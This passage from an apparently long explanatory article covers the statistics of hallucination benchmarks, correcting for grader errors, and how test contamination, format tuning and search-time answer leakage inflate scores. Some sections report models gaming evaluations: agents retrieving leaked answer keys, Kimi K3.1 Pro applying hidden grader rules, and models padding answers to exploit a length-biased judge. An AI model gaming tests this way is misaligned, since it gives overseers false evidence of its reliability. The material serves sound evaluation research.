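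A developer could also apply the threshold outside the model. Moon asked each model whether its own answer was correct and used questions with known answers to convert its response into a probability. Moon then withheld the answer if this probability fell below the threshold, so raising the threshold has to increase abstention. The method worked well at 50% when Moon calibrated it on the test questions. When Moon calibrated it on TriviaQA and applied it to another question set, PopQA, it did worse at 75% than adding the "I abstain" line.

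Kalai and colleagues raise other objections themselves. People rarely tell a chatbot how confident it should be before answering, so a test with a stated penalty is less like ordinary use. The right penalty also depends on the question, since a made-up expansion of an acronym does less harm than a wrong capacity limit for a lift. And if replies are sorted only into right, wrong and abstained, no category fits "I would guess 3 g, but check the guideline", which may be the most useful reply.

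No single penalty suits everyone, but that is no reason to go back to plain accuracy. A tester can publish the number of right, wrong, partial and declined answers, so that readers can compute a score with the penalty that fits their own use.

### Margins of error when claims come in groups

A test covers only a sample of the questions people could ask, so the measured rate depends partly on chance. The standard error is the typical size of this chance variation. For $n$ independent claims and a measured rate $r$, it is $\sqrt{r(1-r)/n}$. *HALLUHARD* has up to 1,500 claims per model for each subject with citations. With 1,500 independent claims, a rate of 30% would have a standard error of 1.2 percentage points, and a 95% interval would extend about 2.3 points either way.

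But those 1,500 claims come from only 100 conversations, with 15 claims in each. If a model misunderstands a court case in its first answer, several later claims may be wrong for the same reason, so 15 claims from one conversation carry less information than 15 from separate ones. For groups of $m$ claims with a correlation of $\rho$ between claims in the same group, the standard error becomes

$$\sqrt{\frac{r(1-r)}{n}\,\bigl(1+(m-1)\rho\bigr)}$$

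This is what the formula gives for a 30% rate:

| Correlation within a conversation | Standard error | 95% interval | Equivalent number of independent claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 points | ±2.3 | 1,500 |
| 0.1 | 1.8 points | ±3.6 | 625 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 points | ±5.3 | 288 |
| 1 | 4.6 points | ±9.0 | 100 |

The correlation of 0.3 is assumed rather than measured, but some correlation is nearly certain because models often repeated their own bad references in later turns. At 0.3, the two-point rise in GPT-5.2-thinking's hallucination rate on legal cases when it had web search is well within the margin of error.

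Adding conversations reduces the standard error much more than adding claims from each one. Spreading the same 1,500 claims over 300 conversations of 5 claims each lowers the standard error from 2.7 to 1.8 points at a correlation of 0.3.

Testers can estimate the interval without knowing the correlation. They can resample whole conversations with replacement, recompute the rate, and repeat this a few thousand times. The spread of the recomputed rates gives the interval. Resampling individual claims instead would separate claims from the same conversation and make the interval too narrow.

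Two models that answer the same questions should also be compared question by question. Suppose model C gets 100 of 1,000 questions wrong and model D gets 80 wrong. If the results are treated as two separate samples, the difference of 2 points has a standard error of 1.3 points and could easily be luck. But if both models got the same 70 questions wrong, C alone was wrong on 30 and D alone on 10. Comparing them question by question then gives a standard error of 0.6 points, and the difference is fairly clear. Moon gets the same benefit by using the same resampled questions for every model. The method can also show no clear difference between models, as it did in the Ukrainian law study.

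AA-Omniscience has 3,000 questions, which gives Claude Fable 5.2's net score a standard error of about 1.2 points if the questions are independent. The model's hallucination rate has a larger standard error, about 2 points, because it depends only on the 630 or so questions that the model didn't answer correctly. As a model answers more questions correctly, fewer count toward its hallucination rate, so the rate becomes less precise. Jackson and colleagues justify running each model only once by noting that scores hardly changed over ten repetitions. That addresses randomness in the model's replies, but a different set of 3,000 questions could still have given a different score.

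### Correcting for the checker's mistakes

A larger sample won't fix a checker that makes systematic mistakes. If a tester knows how often it makes them, though, simple algebra can remove their average effect. Sensitivity, $Se$, is the share of real hallucinations that the checker flags, which is its detection rate on known errors. Specificity, $Sp$, is the share of sound claims that it passes, or one minus its false-alarm rate. If the true hallucination rate is $\theta$, the measured rate is

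$$m = Se\,\theta + (1-Sp)(1-\theta)$$

and solving for $\theta$ gives

$$\theta = \frac{m + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1}$$

Suppose a checker with a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.95 flags 10% of claims. The corrected rate is 0.05 / 0.65, or 7.7%. In 1,000 claims, the checker would flag about 54 of the 77 hallucinations and 46 of the 923 sound claims. The total of 100 flags is close to 77 only because the 23 missed hallucinations partly offset the 46 false alarms.

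The formula for wrong answer keys is a special case of this one, with a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 1 minus the share of wrong keys.

The correction fails most visibly when the measured rate is lower than the false-alarm rate. If the same checker flagged 4% of claims, the corrected rate would be −1.5%. A negative rate means that the specificity estimate is wrong for these answers or that the true rate is too low for this checker to measure.

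The corrected rate can look sensible and still be very uncertain. Suppose the tester estimated the specificity of 0.95 from 200 sound claims. The 95% interval for the specificity runs from about 0.92 to 0.98, so the corrected rate could range from 3% to 12%, before allowing for uncertainty in the sensitivity. If the tester reports 7.7% with a margin based only on the number of claims in the main test, the margin leaves out most of the uncertainty.

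Weak checkers make this worse, because the correction divides by $Se + Sp - 1$. DeBERTa-NLI caught 97% of unsupported scientific claims but also flagged 75% of supported ones. Its divisor is therefore 0.22, so the correction multiplies any error in the measured rate by about 4.5.

The most serious problem is that sensitivity and specificity can vary between sets of answers. Values estimated from planted errors may not hold for the errors models make naturally, and they may differ between models. Suppose the checker flags 10% of claims from each of two models and has a sensitivity of 0.70 for both, but its specificity is 0.95 for the first and 0.92 for the second, perhaps because the second phrases claims in a way that the checker wrongly flags more often. Their true rates are then 7.7% and 3.2%. Using one pair of values for every model would hide this difference, because it widens all the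 gaps between models by the same factor and leaves their order unchanged. Length can have a similar effect, as Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that language models sometimes accept long answers that are wrong.

A safer approach is to have people label a random sample of claims from the test's own answers. Suppose a checker flags 10% of all claims. In a random sample of 300 claims, it flags 12 that people consider sound and misses 6 that they consider hallucinations. The checker has therefore counted 6 too many in 300, or 2 points, so the corrected rate is 8%. This method needs no separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity, and it doesn't depend on planted errors being realistic. However, the margin of error is wide, since the correction alone has a standard error of 1.4 points. The tester also needs a separate sample for each model to detect whether the checker is biased toward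 one of them.

Moon's study is a good example of how to report such checks. People labelled 300 replies without knowing which model had written them or how the grader had judged them, and a second language model labelled them independently. On the 240 replies that Moon drew at random, the main grader, a language model, agreed with the final labels 97.1% of the time, compared with 83.8% for a simple program that matched answers by wording. When Moon reran the main analyses with the simple program as the grader, two of the conclusions changed.

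The audit's random sample included only replies to the prompt without the "I abstain" line, so the 97.1% may not hold for replies to the other prompt, which produced the study's most striking result. The grader probably does at least as well on those, since "I abstain" is hard to misread, but a tester who changes the prompt should sample the new replies.

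## How training on the questions or the format raises scores

A hallucination rate from a fixed question set is a poor guide to how the model will do on other questions if the model was trained on the set's questions or format. Suppose a question asks for the highest daily dose of dorvanil for an adult who weighs 45 kg, and the answer in the key is 3 g. A model can score this point in four ways without becoming more truthful in general.

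1. The question leaks. Someone posts the question set online, a developer's web crawl picks it up, and the model learns that "3 g" follows this question. Its hallucination rate falls on the leaked questions and nowhere else. It also learns any errors in the key, so it can give a false answer and still get the point.

2. The developer trains on similar questions from the same source, such as a hundred others about the same dosing guidelines. The model learns real facts this way, so its rate also falls on new questions about those guidelines. But the test now makes it look more reliable than it is on everything else.

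3. The model learns the form that the grader rewards, which is format tuning. It may learn to give a bare figure instead of a hedged paragraph, to lay out citations so that a program can read them, or to use the exact words that the grader counts as an abstention. Its knowledge stays the same, but some replies move from "hallucination" to "correct" or "abstained".

4. The model finds the answer online during the test, on a page that reproduces the question and its key. A citation check won't catch this, because the page exists and does contain the claim.

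A question set posted online can affect scores both through training and during the test. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) describes a web search for 513 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. For 13.8% of them, the top five results contained the correct answer and more than 30% of the question's eight-word sequences. This figure is rough because a short answer can match by chance and the search would miss a reworded copy of a question.

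### Leaking tests on purpose

The clearest evidence comes from researchers who leak a test deliberately and measure what happens. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Make Your LLM an Evaluation Benchmark Cheater*, continued the training of four small models on more and more of the tests' own material. These are the scores of the largest, Llama 2 7B, on MMLU, the yes/no questions of BoolQ, a Chinese reading test called C3, and the school mathematics problems of GSM8K:

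| Extra training data | MMLU | BoolQ | C3 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 71.7% | 37.7% | 13.0% |
| MMLU's practice set | 51.6% | 82.0% | 78.1% | 2.4% |
| The practice sets of all the tests | 52.2% | 88.7% | 78.3% | 23.9% |
| The same, with the test prompts | 56.0% | 87.9% | 78.6% | 30.2% |
| The same, with the test questions too | 96.3% | 99.1% | 98.6% | 37.6% |

MMLU's practice set consists of questions from other multiple-choice tests, so much of the first gain probably comes from learning the multiple-choice format. The C3 column supports this, since practice questions in English doubled the model's score on C3, which is in Chinese, and adding C3's own practice questions then made almost no difference. MMLU's practice set also cut the score on CoQA, where the model has to answer in its own words, from 25.9% to zero.

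BoolQ's score rose by another 7 points when the training data included its own practice set, which gives some idea of how much questions from the same source help. The other tests' practice sets were added at the same time, so they may account for part of the gain. Adding the test prompts (the instructions and worked examples that come before each question) to the training data raised the MMLU score by 4 points and left the BoolQ score unchanged.

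Once the test questions themselves leaked into the training data, the model got nearly everything right except the mathematics. This is likely because a factual or multiple-choice answer is only a few words or a letter, while a mathematics problem requires a chain of correct steps. If so, experiments on mathematics understate how much a leak raises scores on a factual test.

A real leak would usually raise scores less than this. Zhou and colleagues trained on the leaked data last, whereas a question set picked up by a web crawl is a tiny part of the training data. Model size also matters. The 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo reached only 52.3% on MMLU after training on the test questions.

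In *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment on models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They used five mathematics tests and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. They put half of each test's questions into the fine-tuning data, along with worked answers from a stronger model. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 38.4% after fine-tuning on clean data and 47.2% when the data included the leaked questions, a gain of 8.8 points. Llama 3.1 8B gained 7.4 points. The team also leaked the questions to four models that already had strong reasoning training, and the models' averages rose by 2.7 to 11.8 points.

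The worked answers seem to account for most of the inflation in scores. In another condition, the models generated their own answers to the test questions and received a reward for each right one. Qwen2.5-7B then averaged 39.7%, slightly less than the 40.5% it reached with rewards on clean questions alone. Llama 3.1 8B scored about 2 points higher with the leaked questions than without them. Unlike a worked answer, a reward only marks an answer right or wrong and doesn't supply the solution. The reward training was short, though, and longer training might have had more effect.

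Wang and colleagues gave the contaminated Qwen model further reward training on clean questions, but this did not remove its advantage. They report that its score was still inflated by 7.1 points compared with a clean model that had not received the extra training. Compared with a clean model that had received it, the advantage was 5.0 points, which is still substantial.

Neither team leaked SimpleQA or TruthfulQA, which ask a model to state facts in its own words, into training data, so applying their results to hallucination rates takes some judgment. The closest comparisons, MMLU and BoolQ, offer a fixed choice of answers, so a model that gets a question wrong has picked a wrong answer rather than made one up. Memorisation should still work in much the same way for short free answers.

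### Learning the form of a test

Even without training on a test's questions, developers may add question-and-answer material to the training data or choose the data mix that gives the best test scores. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), who studied this subtler practice in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call it training on the test task and don't regard it as misconduct.

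They tested 56 base models, which have had only the first stage of training, and compared those trained before and after November 2023. Newer models often use more computing power, so they fitted the equation

$$A = \alpha \max(0, \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r$$

Here $A$ is accuracy, $C$ is the computing power used in training, $r$ is the score from random guessing, and $c_e$ is the point where a model starts to beat guessing. $N$ is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so $\theta$ is the newer models' lead at equal computing power. This lead was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

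The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same practice data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 worked problems for GSM8K. This erased the newer models' lead on both benchmarks. The older models improved much more, presumably because the newer ones had already trained on similar data.

For GSM8K, this doesn't show that the models were equally good at mathematics before this training. Training on 600,000 worked problems teaches mathematics as well as the format, and enough of it can hide earlier differences between models.

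The evidence for MMLU is better because part of it involves no extra training. In the usual version, the prompt lists four options and the model answers with a letter. In the "cloze" version, the tester computes how likely the model is to continue the question with each option's text, and counts the most likely one as the model's answer. The newer models had no significant lead in this version. On two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag, they had a lead only after the researchers rewrote the questions in MMLU's format.

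So the newer models' advantage was mainly skill at multiple choice, and two models with the same knowledge could differ by several points on a factual test. Giving the models equal practice moved them by an average of 4.8 places in the MMLU ranking, and one moved by 16. These results are for base models from 2024 or earlier, but Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found similar results for 36 models with instruction or chat training.

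The same problem can affect training meant to reduce false citations. Ovcharov (2026), who checked citations of Ukrainian law against two snapshots in *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle*, also describes an attempt to train a model, Qwen2.5-3B, on the citation graph. A program built a pair of texts from each of 2,244 court decisions, one with the correct citation and the other with a corrupted citation. The training rewarded the model for preferring the correct version. On 224 pairs held back from training, the model chose correctly 99.7% of the time, averaged over three runs.

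The texts in each pair followed the same template and differed only in the citation, so the model could succeed without knowing any law. In about a quarter of the pairs, the program had replaced the article number with one between 9000 and 9999, a range no Ukrainian code reaches. In about half, it had moved the citation to an unrelated code, which clashed with the surrounding wording. The model passed 95% within the first tenth of its training, which fits Ovcharov's view that it had learned these surface signs.

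Those two signs don't explain the whole score, because a program that used them perfectly and guessed on the other quarter of the pairs would get only 87.5%. In that quarter, the corrupted citation named a different article of the same code. Courts cite some articles far more often than others, so the model may have learned which article numbers are common. Frequency would still be a surface sign, and a poor guide to which article governs a dispute.

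Ovcharov concludes that the score is not evidence about citations in freely written answers. A better test would swap neighbouring articles from the same chapter, or use provisions that were no longer in force on the date of the decision. It would also have the trained model write its own answers, so a tester could measure whether its citations had improved.

### Unfamiliar facts can make other answers worse

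Training on difficult questions can also raise the hallucination rate on questions outside the test. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* using PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, and simple factual questions such as who founded an organisation.

They first estimated which facts the model knew. For each question, they gave it ten different sets of worked examples and collected 170 answers in all, ten of them the model's likeliest answer and the rest random samples. If none was right, they counted the fact as unknown. They then fine-tuned the model on different kinds of facts and tested it on separate questions, without documents:

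| Facts used for fine-tuning | Accuracy when training stopped early | Accuracy after 50 passes through the data |
|---|---|---|
| Likeliest answer always right | 40.5% | 40.0% |
| Likeliest answer sometimes right | 43.6% | 43.2% |
| Only random samples ever right | 39.2% | 35.4% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% |
| A natural mix of all four | 43.5% | 41.8% |

Long training on facts the model didn't know did the most damage, including to its recall of facts it had known well. On test questions it had always answered correctly before fine-tuning, its accuracy was 95.6% when training stopped early and 55.8% after 50 passes through the training data.

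Across their experiments, accuracy in per cent roughly followed

$$36.9 + 7.3K - 8.3U$$

where $K$ and $U$ are the known and unknown examples that the model has learned, each as a share of the training set. If half of the training facts are unknown, accuracy is about 40.6% once the model has learned only the known half, and 36.4% once it has learned everything. On types of question that the training data did not cover, both effects were less than half as large.

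A common conjecture is that training a model to state facts it has no basis for teaches it to make other unsupported claims. Gekhman and colleagues explored this conjecture and describe the damage they found as a form of overfitting, in which a model fits its training examples so closely that it does worse on other questions. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes earlier work that suggests another possible cause. In that work, models that had just learned new facts became more likely to produce the new answers in unrelated contexts too.

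This matters for leaked tests because testers often select questions that models get wrong, so a leaked question set consists largely of unfamiliar facts. A developer who fine-tuned a model on those questions could lower its measured hallucination rate while raising the rate on everything else. Stopping training early would avoid most of the harm, but the model would have learned few of the unknown answers by then, so the leak would also bring little benefit. None of the studies described here tested this directly with a hallucination benchmark, and the effect would be weaker if the questions were a small part of a large training mix.

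### Finding the answers during the test

When testers give a model web access to see whether it can find and cite good evidence, it may find the answer key instead. In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) tested search agents on SimpleQA, GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions. For about 3% of the questions, the agents found a copy of the test with its answers on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets. According to the paper's abstract, accuracy on those questions fell after the researchers blocked the site.

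If 3% of a test's questions have leaked, the leak can change a model's score by at most 3 percentage points. That matters little for a model that gets half of the questions wrong. But GPT-5-thinking, with web search, missed only about 5% of SimpleQA, and if it had answered another 3% correctly only because of leaked answers, its error rate without the leak would be about 8%.

In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked beyond Hugging Face to exam-preparation sites and forums. They ran the agent Tongyi Deep Research on six sets of medical questions, some taken from larger tests, and had a language model judge whether each retrieved page gave away the answer. The last column below is calculated from their published counts and leaves out the questions whose answers the agent found online.

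| Test | Questions | Answer found online | Accuracy on all questions | Accuracy without those questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 24.3% | 87.3% | 84.7% |
| MMLU | 544 | 7.7% | 94.9% | 94.4% |
| Medbullets | 298 | 3.0% | 76.2% | 75.8% |
| MedQA | 1,273 | 2.7% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 149 | 2.0% | 24.8% | 23.3% |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 0.9% | 40.6% | 40.3% |

MedMCQA, which comes from Indian medical entrance exams, has the largest leak. The agent's measured error rate on it is 12.7%, compared with 15.3% on the questions whose answers the agent didn't find. That comparison assumes both groups are about equally hard. But most of the benefit of searching seems real, since the same agent scored only 72.5% with search turned off.

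Wang and colleagues report that contamination can inflate scores by up to 4%, which seems too high for leaked answers alone. The figure matches the gap on Humanity's Last Exam between all questions (24.8%) and those with no sign of a leak (20.8%). But they counted any page from a site such as GitHub or Quizlet in the search results as a sign of a leak. The agent found the actual answer to only three of the 149 questions, which could have added 2 points at most. The automatic judge may have missed a few more, since it caught 83% of the leaks in a hand-checked set.

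The agent relied heavily on the leaked answers it found. On MedMCQA, its current answer was right 19% of the time at the step where it retrieved a leaked answer and 79% of the time one step later. This jump overstates the effect, because the researchers counted the agent as wrong whenever it had not yet proposed an answer.

A high leak rate doesn't always inflate scores much. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions. It got 99 right with web search and 97 without, so the leaked answers could raise its score by at most three points. On a test where the model knows less, the same leak rate could raise the score much more.

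Restricting the search to a trusted collection helps prevent leaks only if the test questions come from outside that collection. Valyu Deep Research, which appears to search curated sources such as the biomedical library PubMed, had a leak rate of zero on MedQA but 78% on PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed articles. In a grounding test, though, the model should find the article behind a question, so a tester measuring citations should block copies of the question set and its answer key but leave the source documents available.

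Limiting the search to pages from before the test's release is also an unreliable way to keep out leaked answers. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues) tested date filters on forecasting questions, where a page from after the event gives away the answer. With the filter on, searches still returned pages that directly revealed the answer to 41% of the questions on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo. The percentages may differ for a factual test, but it would rely on the same filters.

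Models can also learn the answers to a search test, so turning off search doesn't remove the problem. The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know* reports that, without web access, the model MiniMax M2.5 solved 44.5% of the tasks in BrowseComp, a test of persistent web research. Some of those answers may come from ordinary knowledge and some from leaked questions, but either way the score with search partly measures memory. In response, the researchers who ran the experiment built *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), whose questions they keep refreshing.

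### Is practising the format unfair?

Leaked answers make a score less informative. Format tuning is harder to judge, because it can bring out knowledge that a model already has. In the experiment by Gekhman and colleagues, the most useful facts to train on were those the model got right only some of the time. After training on them, it correctly answered 69.9% of the test questions that it had previously got right only some of the time, compared with 60.1% after training on facts it always got right. The training data did not contain the tested facts, so the model must have become better at using what it knew. If that improvement carries over to ordinary conversations, users benefit, and the lower score understated what the model could do.

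Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues therefore propose training every model on the same practice data before the test. They argue that testers can't reliably detect or prevent training on the test task. In one check, they trained some older models on the task first, then trained all the older models on the same practice data, and the first group's advantage disappeared. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2025) recommends making this shared training a standard part of testing.

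Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues acknowledge that the proposal has practical drawbacks. Evening out the differences takes a lot of fine-tuning, and suitable practice data may be expensive or unavailable. Outside testers also can't freely retrain the leading commercial models.

Fine-tuning every model on the same practice questions seems a good way to compare what base models know, but it creates two further difficulties for measuring hallucination rates. It changes the model, so the result no longer describes the product that people use. More of the facts in the questions will also be unfamiliar to a weaker model, and by Gekhman and colleagues' results, long training on them could make that model hallucinate more. To measure how often a released chatbot misleads people, it makes more sense to test it without fine-tuning and ask the questions in several formats.

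Some developers have checked whether format or memorisation explains their own gains. In *How2Everything*, Chang, Lo and colleagues (2026) trained models to write step-by-step instructions, using a reward from an automatic judge that looked for errors serious enough to make the instructions fail. The share of instructions without such errors rose by 10 to 13 percentage points in three models. The results bear on hallucination tests only indirectly, because the models wrote practical procedures rather than short factual answers.

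To test whether the gain came from learning a format, the researchers took copies of one model, Olmo 3 7B, saved at different points in its first stage of training, and gave each the same later training. If so, an early copy should have gained about as much as a late one, but the reward training added 3.6 points to the copy saved 10% of the way through and 20.3 points to the finished one.

This is good evidence that the model didn't gain from the format alone. It doesn't rule out that format training brings out existing knowledge, because a copy with more knowledge would have more to bring out.

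To test for memorisation, Chang and colleagues continued training two models on data in which the source web pages for some test items appeared up to ten times. The models nearly memorised the pages, but scores rose by at most 3.3 points for the 7-billion-parameter model and 6.1 points for the 32-billion-parameter model. The larger model's gain was not trivial, given its starting score of 33.3%, and nearly all of it came from seeing each page once. The training data included the source pages but not the test's questions and reference answers, which might have raised scores more.

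The models did exploit the grader in one way, by writing more. Without a separate reward for keeping to the expected length, they wrote 34% to 53% more than the reference instructions and made large apparent gains. The researchers added the length reward because automatic judges tend to favour longer answers. A grader that checks long factual answers could also favour length, and training against it would then raise the score without making any claim more accurate.

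### Splitting a gain into its parts

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model, and its score on a public test of dosing questions rises from 40% to 60%. A tester writes new questions from the same guidelines. The fine-tuned model scores 48% on them in the test's format and 41% when they look like ordinary chat messages. If the original model scores 40% on all three sets, the 20-point gain divides like this:

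| Source of the gain | Calculation | Points |
|---|---|---|
| The test's exact questions | 60 − 48 | 12 |
| The test's format | 48 − 41 | 7 |
| Anything that carries over to new questions in a new format | 41 − 40 | 1 |

If the model never abstains, its measured hallucination rate has fallen from 60% to 40%, but it still answers 59% of new questions in a chat falsely. Even the drop from 60% to 59% could easily be due to chance, since it is a difference of one percentage point on 1,000 questions.

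The calculation depends on the original model's scores, so the tester has to run both models on every set. Suppose the new questions in the test's format are easier, and the original model scores 45% on them. The fine-tuned model has then gained only 3 points on those questions, and 17 of the 20 points come from training on the exact questions.

Using the same guidelines for all the sets also hides the effect of training on questions from that source. If the developer had trained the model on other questions about these guidelines, any facts it learned would raise its score on the new questions too. To find out whether the model also improved on other material, the tester would need a set drawn from different documents, such as another country's dosing guidelines.

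The 7 points for format count as an improvement only for some uses. A hospital that will send the model questions in exactly the test's format can expect fewer false answers, but a patient who types a question into a chat window can't expect the same benefit.

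## Testing for inflated scores and keeping a question set usable

Outside testers can rarely search a developer's training data, so they have to look for signs of a leak in the model's answers.

### Public and private questions

The easiest check compares a model's score on published questions with its score on similar questions that the tester keeps private. Suppose a model with a net score of 40 on AA-Omniscience learned the answers to half of the public questions. Its public score would rise to about 70, while its private score would stay at 40.

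Artificial Analysis compared 86 models' scores on public and private questions when it launched AA-Omniscience v1.1 in October 2026. The correlation between public and private scores was 0.991, and public scores were 0.2 points lower on average. Training on the public questions would have raised the public scores, so the result is evidence against a widespread leak.

The models probably had little chance to train on those questions, though. Artificial Analysis had dropped the previously published questions, so the current public ones probably became available only around the launch. If so, the comparison mainly shows that the public and private questions are about equally hard, which is still useful because a large gap in a later model would then be suspicious.

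Jackson and colleagues explain that, for the original version, the company chose the public questions so that models' results on them would closely match their results on the full set. This selection therefore produced some of the agreement between the two sets of results at that launch.

An average over many models can also hide an inflated score for one of them. If one of the 86 models had gained 17 points from leaked questions, the mean difference would have moved by only 0.2 points. But the gap for a single model, such as Claude Fable 5.2, has a margin of error of about 8 points if a tenth of the 3,000 questions are public, so a 5-point gain from leaked questions could easily go unnoticed.

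Comparing the two groups of questions can't reveal format tuning, because both ask for a short, exact answer and score abstention above a wrong guess. If a model learns to abstain on 20% of questions it used to get wrong, its net score rises by 20 points on both groups and the gap between them stays at zero. The comparison also wouldn't reveal a leak of the private questions if the model had learned both groups equally well.

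### Newly written questions

If the whole question set is public, the tester can write new questions of the same kind and check whether the model does worse on them. Researchers have done this with grade-school mathematics.

The new questions have to be as hard as the old ones, which is difficult to arrange. If the old set was filtered for difficulty, as SimpleQA was, a new set without that filter would probably be easier, and the higher scores on it could hide a leak. Also testing models trained before the original set came out is a good safeguard. If these older models score 50% on both sets and a newer model scores 80% on the old set and 70% on the new one, the 10-point gap is probably not due to difficulty.

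Small leaks are hard to detect this way. With 1,000 questions in each set and scores around 60%, the difference between the two scores has a margin of error of about 4 points.

Writing good questions is also expensive. *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 448 questions in GPQA cost more than $120,000, or about $270 each.

### Rewording questions and changing their details

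Rewriting the existing questions takes much less work. A tester can reword a question and keep its answer, or change a detail so that the answer changes too. Suppose the dorvanil guideline allows 4 g for adults of 50 kg or more. If the tester changes the patient's weight from 45 kg to 60 kg and the model still answers 3 g, it may have memorised the original question or it may have overlooked the change. To distinguish between these, the tester should make similar changes to questions the model can't have seen and compare how often it gives the old answer.

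Changing a question to test for inflated scores can also make it harder. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports results from MaxxBench, which alters the requirements or starting code of 89 familiar programming tasks. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash completed 75.8% of the original tasks and 62.5% of the altered ones, and Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. These drops could mean that both models had overfitted to the original tasks or that the altered tasks are harder, and their similar size fits either explanation.

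It is stronger evidence of a leak when a model follows information that it could only have got from the test. Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker found that Kimi K3.1 Pro sometimes stated rules from the hidden grading tests of Terminal-Bench, a set of computer tasks, as if they were part of its instructions. When the researchers edited a task to contradict one of these rules, the model kept applying the old rule. *Benchleaking* reports a repeat of the experiment in which the model stated apparent hidden rules on 9 of 63 tasks while solving them, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor.

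Some of these could be good guesses. In one task, Kimi K3.1 Pro gave the four vocal ranges that the hidden test used for a Bach-style chorale, but it could have guessed them from the standard ranges in music textbooks. Guessing doesn't easily explain why the model would keep applying a rule that its instructions contradict.

### Can rewriting rescue a leaked test?

Some researchers hope to make a leaked test usable again by rewriting it. Sun and colleagues tried 20 ways of doing this. They took ten models with 3 to 34 billion parameters and checked with three detection methods that none seemed to have been trained on the tests already. They then trained the models on the test questions, either once, mixed with 20,000 ordinary examples ("mild"), or three times with nothing else ("intensive").

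Let $R(M, D)$ be the list of right and wrong results that model $M$ gets on test $D$, and let $H$ be the share of questions on which two such lists differ. $D^S$ is the rewritten test and $M^D$ is the model after training on the original. Sun and colleagues define

$$\text{fidelity} = 1 - H\bigl(R(M,D),\,R(M,D^S)\bigr)$$

$$\text{resistance} = 1 - H\bigl(R(M,D^S),\,R(M^D,D^S)\bigr)$$

A rewritten test has high fidelity if a model that hasn't been trained on the test questions gets the same ones right before and after the rewrite. It has high resistance if training the model on the original test hardly changes its results on the rewritten one.

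These are the averages after intensive training for TruthfulQA and for RepliQA, a set of questions about invented documents:

| Change to the questions | TruthfulQA fidelity | TruthfulQA resistance | RepliQA fidelity | RepliQA resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 68.7% | 100% | 59.7% |
| Synonyms | 92.2% | 68.0% | 96.4% | 68.8% |
| Translation into Chinese and back | 88.4% | 70.4% | 99.5% | 59.7% |
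| Translation into Chinese | 77.9% | 69.1% | 96.2% | 95.9% |
| ITD, which combines several kinds of rewording | 79.1% | 74.2% | 96.3% | 72.7% |
| MPA, which also adds and reorders answer options | 71.6% | 72.5% | 95.7% | 80.3% |

On TruthfulQA, training on the test changed the results for 31% of the original questions, and the best rewording reduced this only to 26%. None of the 16 methods that kept a question's meaning was significantly better on all five tests than leaving the questions unchanged.

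The high figures that make translation into Chinese look like an excellent remedy for RepliQA are probably misleading. The leak mostly turned wrong answers into right ones, which suggests that the clean models had failed nearly every question. If the trained models also failed when the questions were in Chinese, both measures would be high even though the translated test was useless for telling models apart.

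The other four methods used GPT-4 or a similar model to write new questions based on the old ones. All four had significantly higher resistance on both tests Sun and colleagues tried, and the best reached about 97% on MMLU. Their fidelity on MMLU was only 66% to 70%. Sun and colleagues treat this as a serious weakness, but it matters less for estimating a hallucination rate, because two sets of questions can give the same average rate even if some new questions are harder or easier than the ones they replaced.

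Wrong answer keys are a bigger worry. The model that writes the questions also supplies the answers, and some of those answers are wrong. Rewording a question can also make its original answer wrong, as happened when "At what age can you vote?" was changed into a question about the United States. Someone has to check the rewritten questions, which cancels much of the saving.

### Getting a model to recite the test

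The most direct evidence of a leak is a model reciting questions from the set. Testers usually show a base model a few solved examples and then a question. If nothing stops it after the answer, a base model tends to go on writing questions in the same style. *Benchleaking* let four base models continue this way on 20 question sets and compared the output with the rest of each set, excluding anything that had appeared in the prompt. It counted a question as leaked only if the model reproduced it exactly, along with its answer options or accompanying text and the correct answer.

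Given one OpenBookQA question, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base model wrote 15 more, 14 of which matched the test exactly. On the programming test HumanEval, it reproduced the next four problems in order, including the misspelling "examble". These matches are very hard to explain unless the tests were in the training data.

The table shows the share of questions that each model recited in full on six of the sets:

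| Test | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Hy3-preview | MiMo-V2.5 | ERNIE-5.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.3% | <0.1% | 0.3% | <0.1% |
| MMLU | <0.1% | <0.1% | 0.5% | 6.9% |
| GPQA | 0% | 0% | 0% | 34.6% |
| GSM8K | 0.8% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 80.1% |
| OpenBookQA | 0% | 0% | 0% | 85.4% |
| HumanEval | 9.1% | 6.7% | 73.8% | 96.3% |

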